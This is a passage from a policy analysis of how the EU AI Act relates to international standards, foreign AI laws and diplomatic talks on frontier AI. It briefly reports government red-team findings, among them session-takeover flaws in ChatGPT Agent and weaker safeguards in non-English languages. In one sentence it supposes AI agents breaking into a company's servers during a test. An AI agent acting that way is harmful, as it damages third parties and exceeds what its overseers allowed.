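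NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, but it is free and many American companies already use it. An AI law in force in Texas since January 2026 gives some protection from liability to companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Faveri and colleagues note that President Biden assigned NIST further work on safe and trustworthy AI in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In his AI Action Plan, Trump then told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A company that bases its compliance on NIST's work therefore depends partly on American politics.

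NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave the centre its present name and tasks, which include resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. The centre is therefore both a scientific partner of the EU and an official opponent of rules like the EU's.

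The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, issues voluntary recommendations, but governments with few engineers of their own can put them straight into purchasing rules. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies had made every proposal on surveillance technology at the ITU over the previous three years. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the United States organised opposition in 2021 to proposed standards that would have allowed facial recognition "in ways that could threaten human rights". These standards concern surveillance equipment, so the ITU matters more for the EU's rules on biometric systems than for its rules on frontier models.

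### What an international standard would do to European rules

The EU can work through ISO and IEC instead of competing with them. Agreements between the European and international standards bodies let them develop standards together or adopt each other's work, and the Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law. World trade rules also push governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. If ISO adopted the main requirements of EN 18286, Brazil's government could use them without appearing to copy the EU, and a company there might follow them even if Brazilian law didn't require it.

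The EU would have to negotiate an international standard with countries that have different laws. A duty to protect fundamental rights could become advice to consider "stakeholder concerns", because China and the United States would both have to accept the wording. CEN and CENELEC could then adopt the weaker version as a European standard. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but by then companies would have certificates for the international version and would press the Commission to accept them.

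JTC 21 declined joint development in 2024, which kept it in control of the text but gave up the easiest way of spreading it. That was probably right for the Act, because a standard that fell short of the legal requirements would let companies be presumed compliant even if they did not meet them. But it also makes separate systems of standards more likely. SC 42 and JTC 21 are both drafting standards on logging and on human oversight. Companies can cheaply keep two sets of records if the versions differ only in paperwork, but they are more likely to build to the stricter version if the two require different designs.

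### Who decides how to test frontier models

None of these standards explains how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing. ISO and IEC are working on testing and on the risks of generative AI, but their consensus process takes years, and a frontier model can be out of date within months.

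The Code of Practice provides a procedure instead. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's commitment on who manages systemic risk inside a company. A developer has to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. This guidance serves some of the purposes of a standard, but it does not provide a presumption of conformity.

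Developers and the specialists they hire still design most AI safety tests. Each developer decides in its own framework which abilities to measure and which results count as dangerous. Because developers also have the earliest access to their models, regulators often learn about a new type of test only after a company has used it.

Governments have set up institutes to catch up on testing AI models. Ten founding members, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The institutes test models together to find out whether their methods give the same results. In one exercise, they translated prompts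 into ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The network can't require developers to do anything, but its members can agree faster than ISO on what makes a good test.

### The AI Office beside the British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has the strongest technical position of the three. It has had about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, compared with 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which other institutes and developers now use. Developers also give it early access to models, including Mythos.

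CAISI has an advantage because it is part of the government that most frontier developers answer to. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another known weakness, they would have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Both institutes' work led to changes in products sold worldwide, and neither used legal powers to get them. There is no public case of the AI Office achieving anything comparable.

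The AI Office has legal authority under Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate models with methods that reflect the state of the art. Suppose the British institute publishes a better test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack lasting several hours, and leading developers adopt it. The AI Office could then ask a developer that still relied on short quizzes why it had fallen behind, so European law would make the British method hard to avoid.

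This gives the EU real influence, but that influence depends on other people's work. Institutes keep some of their most sensitive tests secret, especially on biological weapons, and the AI Office cannot enforce a method it has never seen. It has tried to buy expertise through a 2025 tender, worth about €9 million, for help with evaluating dangerous capabilities. It could also contribute its own evidence, because it can demand access that the British have to request. But in its first months of enforcement it sent letters rather than running tests, so it has had little evidence to offer so far.

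### Joint revision instead of export

Crum's article in Internet Policy Review offers a theory of this mixture of borrowing and enforcement. Crum argues that because nobody knows which rules will work best for AI, each government chooses its own tools, watches what others achieve and copies what seems useful. The rules may become more alike over time, but no government sets them for the rest. On this view, if the AI Act spreads, it will be because regulators keep revising their rules in response to one another's experience.

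Crum concludes that the EU AI Act leaves so much open that it is a poor template for other countries to copy directly. Much of the Act sets out procedures, leaves the technical content to standards and codes, and lets companies justify their own choices. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have close links to international bodies, and the experts who write the codes bring knowledge from other markets.

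The evidence on frontier models partly supports this account. The Code drew on frameworks that developers had already written, and the institutes compare their methods across borders. But in most known cases, the EU has learned from others. OpenAI changed its products after British and American tests, and California refused to treat the EU's Code as equivalent to its own rules. Joint revision would also require other governments to change their methods because of the AI Office's findings, and there is no clear example of that.

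Crum's picture of regulators in conversation fits high-risk systems less well. JTC 21 chose to write its own standards on risk and quality management, and the EU postponed its rules because those standards were late. There is no sign that the EU had compared results with another country, so this was hardly joint revision. The Brussels effect doesn't describe the case either, since companies outside Europe have had almost no finished standards to adopt. CAISI's orders to secure American dominance are also hard to reconcile with Crum's picture, and he acknowledges that Trump's return and DeepSeek's success have made cooperation harder.

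The next versions of the standards will be a better test of Crum's theory. ISO normally reviews its standards after five years, which for ISO/IEC 42001 means December 2028, a year after the first high-risk rules begin to apply. By then European companies should have some experience with EN 18286. If the international standard adopts requirements that proved useful in Europe, and EN 18286 drops those that did not, the theory will look much stronger.

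## How far other governments copy the EU

Several countries have borrowed parts of the EU's AI Act, mostly the rules for high-risk products and hardly ever the duties on developers of frontier models. EU policymakers intended the Act as a blueprint for other countries, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders*. They hoped it would spread as European data protection law had, which dozens of governments copied. European technical standards can spread without foreign legislation, but to copy a law, a government has to want the rules, pass them and find officials to enforce them.

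### How laws spread

Brazil's 2018 data protection law closely follows the GDPR. The GDPR was well suited to copying because its main principles were old and made sense on their own: a company should collect data for a stated purpose, keep it no longer than necessary and let people see what it holds about them. European governments had agreed on most of these principles in a 1981 treaty. The AI Act is harder to separate from the EU's legal system. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) describes it as both a product-safety law and a fundamental-rights law, with 113 articles and 13 annexes.

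Exporters can also lobby their own government to adopt a European rule. A company that already complies has little to lose, and its local competitors would have to start complying. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, praised the GDPR in Brussels in October 2018 and called for a federal privacy law in the United States. But Almada notes that businesses may lobby against an EU rule if they find it too burdensome or can meet it with a separate European product. A developer that prepares paperwork only for the EU has no reason to want the same requirement at home. OpenAI came closest to lobbying for a European rule when it asked California to accept the EU's Code, but it wanted to avoid a second set of duties.

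Trade gives governments a stronger reason to copy the GDPR than to copy the AI Act. Companies can send Europeans' personal data freely to countries whose protection the Commission considers adequate, but they need extra legal safeguards to send it elsewhere. Japan added special rules for European data before the Commission approved it in January 2019. South Korea made its data protection authority more independent before it won approval in December 2021. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, because a Korean company may sell AI in the EU if its product complies, whatever Korean law requires. Article 39 lets the EU accept testing bodies from countries with which it has an agreement. That could make it easier to export high-risk products to the EU, but frontier models don't go through such bodies.

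The EU can also train foreign regulators and help build their institutions. European data protection authorities had decades of cases to teach from when the GDPR took effect. But the AI Office has enforced the rules on AI models only since August 2026, and its small evaluation unit already has to monitor every frontier developer.

Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, according to CEPA, a Washington research centre. This is weak evidence of the Act's appeal elsewhere, because Norway takes part in the EU's single market under a treaty that generally obliges it to adopt such laws.

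### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on what other governments have written. They chose places that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the EU itself.

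Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official sources in each place for rules on general-purpose AI. A document qualified if it defined these models or a type of them, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to them. Loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction always counted as such risks. The researchers found 101 documents, including statutes, national strategies and unpassed bills, and split them into provisions. For each provision, they recorded who should do what and whether it is legally binding. For Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, they recorded a binding duty on a developer to test its model. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded an absence, which gave them 382 provisions and 205 absences in four areas.

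| Area | What counts | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic risk assessment | Duties to assess harm to a whole sector or society | 46% of provisions put the duty on a public authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Tests of a model, or checks on claims about it | 6 of 136 provisions are binding; 90 involve self-assessment |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans, and rules for noticing when someone breaks them | 90 of 127 bans concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes |
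| Serious incident reporting | Duties to notify someone after serious harm | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own |

Most of the 382 provisions are advice, and only 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Governments still address the same subjects. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas according to the abstract, but fifteen according to the conclusion. The difference may be due to Taiwan, which has provisions on evaluation in the results table but none according to the text.

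The paper is also inconsistent about whether any government outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. According to the abstract, none does, but the main text counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a requirement. Under Article 30, companies offering high-impact AI must make an effort to obtain certification first. This is much weaker than the EU's requirement to test a model, so the abstract's answer is better.

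Schwab and colleagues found that the AI Act's idea of high-risk uses has spread, but no other jurisdiction in the sample has adopted its category of general-purpose AI models by name. Seventeen jurisdictions define some form of general-purpose AI. Fifteen of them use a written description or the kind of content the AI produces, and only the EU and South Korea also use a compute threshold.

The study is a working paper, and its authors invite corrections. They based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well, and including it raises the totals for binding law. The team found 59 binding provisions outside the EU. They chose the sample partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages are not representative of the world. An AI model helped extract 471 of the 587 records, though a researcher checked each one. The team examined legal texts and, apart from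 a few expert interviews, has no evidence of how companies respond to them. It also didn't trace where each rule came from, so a resemblance to the AI Act may have another cause.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest equivalent to the EU's rules for models. Like the AI Act, it puts extra duties on AI in areas such as hiring, loans and medical care, and it makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

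The Korean threshold for those models is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The special duties apply only if the model is also state of the art and poses a severe risk. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would therefore have safety duties in Europe but none of the special ones in Korea. President Biden had used 10^26 in an order of October 2023, so Korean officials may have taken the figure from him.

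South Korea rejected much of the rest. According to CEPA, the Korean law has no outright bans like the EU's and requires no outside audit before launch. The highest fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, while the illustrative developer in the earlier sections could be fined up to €600 million in the EU. Korean officials can also order a company to correct a violation, which would worry a large developer more than the fine. They have promised at least a year without fines, so the first could come in early 2027.

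The Act also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found one only in voluntary guidance for financial companies. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a rule for the most powerful models, which might fill part of the gap.

### Japan

Japan's AI law of May 2025 contains no risk categories and no fines. It set up an AI headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. In February 2024, members of the governing party outlined a stricter law, with safety duties and penalties for developers of the most powerful models, but the government chose to promote AI instead. Japan led the G7's 2023 work on advanced AI, so where its guidance resembles European rules, the EU is not the only likely source.

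Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A June 2026 guideline requires companies that supply generative AI to the government to complete check sheets on testing. Ministries verify the product before release and again after a major update to the model. A developer that wants those contracts may have to produce much the same evidence as it would for a European customer. The guideline doesn't apply to developers that don't sell to the Japanese government.

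### Brazil

Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, borrows more from the EU than Japan's law does. It would ban AI uses that pose excessive risk and place duties on high-risk ones. It would also require developers to report serious incidents, although Article 42 lets the authorities for each sector set the deadline. The bill goes further than EU law on individual rights and on payment for authors whose work developers use in training. It would cap fines at 50 million reais (roughly €8 million) per violation, so they would matter far less to a large developer than EU fines.

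The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk rules. At the end of July 2026 it was still in committee in the lower house, more than three years after its introduction.

Brazil's 18 binding provisions come from criminal, electoral and judicial rules. For example, the body that oversees Brazil's courts requires them to report harmful incidents with generative AI within 72 hours. That deadline is stricter than the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is "without undue delay", but it applies to Brazilian courts and not to AI developers such as OpenAI.

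### Vietnam

Vietnam, which is not in the mapping, has turned more of the EU's approach to AI products into law than Brazil has. In December 2025 its National Assembly passed an AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems must be checked against the legal requirements before use (a conformity assessment), and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can read. Older systems have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

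The Omnibus delayed the EU's own high-risk rules until December 2027, so Vietnamese companies will have practical experience with rules of this type before European companies do. But Vietnam's law concentrates on products and sets no compute threshold like the EU's. It also includes a development fund and places where companies can test new products under relaxed rules. A Vietnamese hospital that buys a diagnostic program gets protection similar to a European hospital's, but the developer of the model behind the program has few new obligations.

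### Why there are few close copies

CEPA's analysis, which predates Vietnam's law, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill had already died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. The AI Act may be too complicated to copy, an explanation CEPA takes from Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin. It combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes, and even EU lawyers have trouble reading it. Vietnam's law has only 35 articles, which suggests that complexity stops governments from copying the whole Act but not from taking its main ideas.

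The Act also depends on other EU laws. Real Instituto Elcano compared it with nine malicious uses of AI and judged that it covers only state surveillance extensively. For fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, European legislators relied partly on the Digital Services Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and criminal law. A country that copied the AI Act alone would therefore lack much of Europe's protection, and few governments want to adopt all of these laws.

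The institute overstates some gaps in the EU rules. The Code of Practice specifically requires developers to examine the danger of biological weapons, though the institute says only general risk-management duties cover it. The July 2026 amendments also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, both of which the institute had listed as missing. Its premise that a law needs full coverage to influence others is also doubtful, since South Korea borrowed a compute threshold regardless of how well the AI Act deals with fraud.

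According to CEPA, Marco Almada and Anca Radu, researchers in Luxembourg, attribute the AI Act's limited influence abroad to timing, because the EU moved ahead while the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe were still working on common approaches. The GDPR, by contrast, built on a 1981 data protection treaty and more than two decades of common EU law. Their argument fits the Commission's first draft, from April 2021, better than the final Act. By the time the Act entered into force, the OECD had revised its AI principles and the G7 had issued its code of conduct. Governments seeking a common approach could have used those texts, and most still chose lighter rules than the EU's.

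Economic growth best explains how far other governments copy the EU. A start-up under the EU's high-risk rules has to pay for assessments and documents before it earns anything, whereas Japan and Britain let companies release products first and watch for problems. According to CEPA, South Korea's law comes with tax breaks and research funds. Schwab and colleagues found the most demanding bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, while countries with larger AI industries mostly preferred voluntary rules. The EU weakened the case for copying its high-risk rules when it postponed them, partly out of concern for competitiveness.

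None of those four bills had passed by the end of July 2026, so growth is probably not the whole explanation. In Chile, an expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's text followed the AI Act closely and that companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

### When European rules don't fit

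A poorer country that copies the AI Act could end up worse off. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) collects objections to importing European rules into countries with different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. A law that requires independent audits achieves little where nobody can carry them out. It may still burden local start-ups, which cannot leave, while foreign developers ignore it.

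The EU's priorities may also be wrong for other governments. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 lists environmental damage among the main risks of AI, including electronic waste and data centres that compete for water. It also covers unemployment, unequal access to AI and the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity. Little in Chapter V of the EU AI Act would help a government with these problems. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, so for many governments the more urgent problem is getting any benefit from AI.

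The objection is strongest against the detailed rules for products and weaker against testing AI models for biological weapons risks, because a pathogen would be at least as dangerous in Nigeria as in the EU. But Nigeria can't make OpenAI run such a test by copying Article 55, because it lacks the EU's market and staff. It could gain more by working with an authority that has both. Schwab and colleagues report Iradukunda's suggestion that countries record serious incidents using the categories in the EU's Code and share them with the AI Office, which can question the developer. Those countries would have little say over which cases the AI Office pursues.

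Okolo and Raji also criticise African drafts that don't follow the EU. One Nigerian bill requires risk assessments but defines no levels of risk and sets few technical requirements. A Kenyan bill from 2023 drew complaints about its narrow approach and weak enforcement. Drafting a law locally doesn't solve the shortage of specialists, and a government with few of them may do better to adapt selected European provisions than to start from scratch.

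### Leicht's case against regulating developers from abroad

In January 2026, Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that even a well-designed law outside the United States and China would do little to change frontier AI. He was criticizing the safety advocates who promote such laws.

One argument starts from the claim that conditions for selling a model are, in practice, rules about how to develop it. That is true of safeguards trained into the model, but much less true of documentation and regional filters.

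Leicht's next premise is that developers comply only while the rules are bearable. Once a rule becomes a nuisance, a company can use its own economic weight and ask the American government to intervene. Leicht calls the Code's safety chapter an effective tool and says the Act's general weaknesses apply least to it, but he doubts that the chapter would survive a serious conflict. The Commission has so far only questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but it fined Google despite American threats, so its record doesn't settle the matter.

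Leicht also thinks the GDPR succeeded because few politicians were paying attention. Officials settled the details, companies built their systems around them, and by the time opposition grew the law was hard to remove. Politicians are already paying attention to AI, and he expects that even a Democratic president would not invite Europeans to regulate American companies. The White House's objections to the Code support his view. But public attention can also help regulation, as the AI safety bills in Congress show.

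He also sees drawbacks. Opponents in Washington can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and at home, a government that uses its influence to promote global safety has less left for its own interests. He offers little evidence of how large these drawbacks are. California's SB 53 and the bills modelled on it advanced while the EU was enforcing its own law, so association with Europe has not stopped them.

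Leicht also doubts that the Code's transparency is worth much more than SB 53's. As written, the EU's rules go considerably further, but his doubt is reasonable until the AI Office uses its power to test a model itself.

Leicht concludes that middle powers should prepare for models they can't control. Criminals may target rich countries with slow governments, and income may move from local workers to American companies that those countries can't tax. He wants public money for defences against misuse and a national plan for the economy. Schwab and colleagues summarise this as governing how people and companies use AI, but Leicht's essay is more about preparation than about new laws on use.

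The mapping confirms that most middle powers already focus on regulating how AI is used. They ban particular uses nearly four times as often as capabilities, and many of the duties they impose fall on companies and public bodies that use AI. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues therefore say these governments have already made the change Leicht recommends.

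The mapping doesn't show that middle powers were right to avoid binding frontier developers, or that rules on use work better. Hardly any of them have tried to bind a developer, so the mapping can't be used to determine whether such laws fail or governments simply avoided the attempt. Leicht's premises also don't fully support his conclusion, because a government can pay for software patches and still demand a safety report. He replies that safety advocates have too few people and too little political capital to pursue both, which may be true of a small campaign group but is less convincing for the EU.

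In a podcast interview that Reed summarises, Leicht also says allied democracies should remove the weakness his argument rests on by jointly building their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. The projects European companies presented in Paris in December 2026 were worth less than 1% of that.

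## Whether international talks include or bypass the EU

Governments that cannot bind frontier developers on their own can try to agree on common rules. The EU takes part in most international forums on AI, and in autumn 2026 its leaders pushed for a worldwide agreement. Meanwhile, the United States and China were holding talks without the EU.

### What a seat at the table is worth

A government that helps write an agreement has a say in what it covers. If negotiators chose California's threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer with a model just below it would still have to give the AI Office an evaluation, but could argue that other governments saw no need for one. If they chose the EU's threshold of 10^25, the EU's requirement would look normal.

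The definition of an incident matters in the same way. If an agreement counted only incidents with deaths or injuries, it would leave out the attack on Hugging Face, and only the EU would ask for a report. Negotiators also have to decide who may inspect a model to verify compliance and which governments see the results.

The government that supplies the first draft has another advantage, because the others have to argue for each change. If it submits its own law as the draft, its companies already comply with much of the final text. But international texts can also shape EU law. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. The OECD revised that definition in November 2023, while EU lawmakers were finishing the Act.

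### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump met Xi three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The earlier meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

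That agreement has two parts, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel can help governments that agree on little else. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory break into a Chinese company's servers during a test. A quick message from Washington could persuade Beijing that this was an accident, not an attack by the American state. But American officials can only pass on what the companies have noticed and told them.

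In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes the same contrast. Trump objected to worldwide regulation, so his position did not rule out a deal with China alone.

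The most specific result concerned military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent's account comes from a television interview. In the Chinese state news agency's account, which Rediff also quotes, Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

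China also promised more cooperation on AI in its official summary, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology only days earlier, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so a dispute over chips could easily interrupt talks about safety.

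### What the two powers could settle alone

The United States and China could settle military questions without Europe, and the AI Act would not constrain them because it excludes military uses. They could also agree to test their most capable models for weapons and cyberattack risks before release. Since most frontier developers are in the two countries, such a deal could cover nearly all the models that worry Europeans, including Chinese open models. Europeans would benefit from the tests but have no say in which risks they covered.

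A deal between the US and China could not change a developer's legal obligations in the EU. OpenAI would still need to have a copyright policy, provide a summary of its training content, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission could also restrict a model that both the US and Chinese governments considered safe.

A bilateral channel would also leave Europeans without some information. A deal that required the United States to warn China about agents like those on the German website DseWiki would not require it to warn Germany. If the two powers treated their test results as military secrets, American law might forbid a developer from sharing evidence that the AI Office requested.

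### Where the EU already has a seat

| Forum | The EU's position | Main result on AI | Binding? | The two powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 | Takes part fully, though it is not one of the seven countries | Code of conduct for developers, 2023 | No | United States only |
| Council of Europe | Negotiated and signed the treaty | Convention on AI and human rights, 2024 | Yes, for those that ratify | United States signed |
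| United Nations | Observer; its 27 member states vote | Scientific panel and global dialogue | No | Both are members |
| AI summits | Takes part and signs declarations | Declarations and company pledges | No | Both have taken part |
| G20 | Full member | Principles on emerging technologies, 2026 | No | Both are members |

The G7's work is closest to the EU's safety rules. Its Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023, produced a code of conduct that asks developers to assess risks before and after release, report incidents and invest in security. The European Commission helped write the code and endorsed it alongside the seven governments. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report through the OECD on how they follow it, but nobody can fine a company that doesn't. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, which will make it harder for the EU to get stricter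 rules through the G7.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, Norway, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. A year after opening for signature, it still lacked them. The EU signed on behalf of its member states, but it is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its own ratification would not count towards the three.

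The negotiations over this convention also show that taking part in talks guarantees the EU little. The United States wanted to limit the treaty to public authorities, while the Commission wanted it to cover companies too. The final text requires each party to address risks from private companies but lets it choose how. The EU can comply through the AI Act, but another government could comply with much weaker measures. The convention also has no equivalent of the duty to test frontier models in Article 55 of the AI Act.

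The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without prescribing policy, and their mandate excludes military AI. The United States opposed the panel's appointment. The dialogue lets almost every country speak, which helps governments that are not invited to other forums. But it is poorly suited to settling a testing threshold because it has so many participants and cannot bind any of them.

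The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States, China and the EU all signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. The next summit, in Seoul, produced the voluntary commitments that Zhipu AI joined. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. By then the summits had moved away from safety, and New Delhi dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits, which made it easier for everyone to sign.

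The G20 took a similar direction under the American presidency. In September 2026, its members agreed on principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed up innovation, investment and growth (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). Any later G20 safety agreement would have to build on those principles or work around them.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for international oversight of frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution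 that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The call is not binding. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. The organisers deliberately chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

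InfoCom counts 22 countries, but the list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed for the EU. The list includes Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which also belongs to China's WAICO. The United States, China and Britain are absent. Only eight of the EU's 27 national governments had signed at the launch, and France, Italy and Poland had not. The Commission therefore supports the idea more firmly than the EU as a whole does.

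*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump responded the next day by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Stubb had expected this kind of opposition. He prefers a body inside the UN, but DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* quotes him as wanting to keep other options open so that people do not reject the plan because it carries the UN's name. Støre suggested the G7 and G20 as more focused places to begin.

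*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre has compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they volunteer. On those terms, an AI agency could require inspections everywhere except in the two countries that build most frontier models. Inspectors can also weigh and seal uranium, but they cannot seal a model's parameters, which a developer can copy in minutes, so they would have to rely more on monitoring large data centres and testing models.

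### Canada's stability board and the Paris pledge

Canada has proposed a "technology stability board", named after the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to watch for risks to the world's financial system. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including the European Commission and the European Central Bank. Its recommendations are not binding, but its members usually write them into their own laws. If Canada copied this design, the EU's AI Office would be an obvious member and could use the AI Act to make the new board's recommendations binding in Europe.

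Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants the country's proposed board to evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This would go further than the Financial Stability Board, on which the proposal is modelled, because that board does not inspect individual banks. Solomon discussed the idea with G7 ministers on 22 September. On 3 December he called it urgent but would not confirm that the board would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

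In another pledge, made in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). EU law already requires developers with models on the EU market to do these tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The pledge could still help if companies send their warnings to governments that have no such law.

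### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham, the prime minister, said in September that he would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he told members of parliament that he wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

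Burnham's compact would have four principles. Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents. Independent experts should assess how well developers manage those risks. The public should share in the benefits, for example in medicine. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami later in December.

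The compact's legal form is still undecided. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico analysis from early December, describes a two-stage plan. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. The first stage could resemble the White House accord.

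The timetable is slow for a danger that Burnham describes as urgent. No separate session on AI is likely in Miami, and government negotiators would work out the framework for a deal in the months up to March 2027. Enikos reports that Burnham told MPs November 2027 would be "too late" to agree on safeguards. An MP from his party called the approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted.

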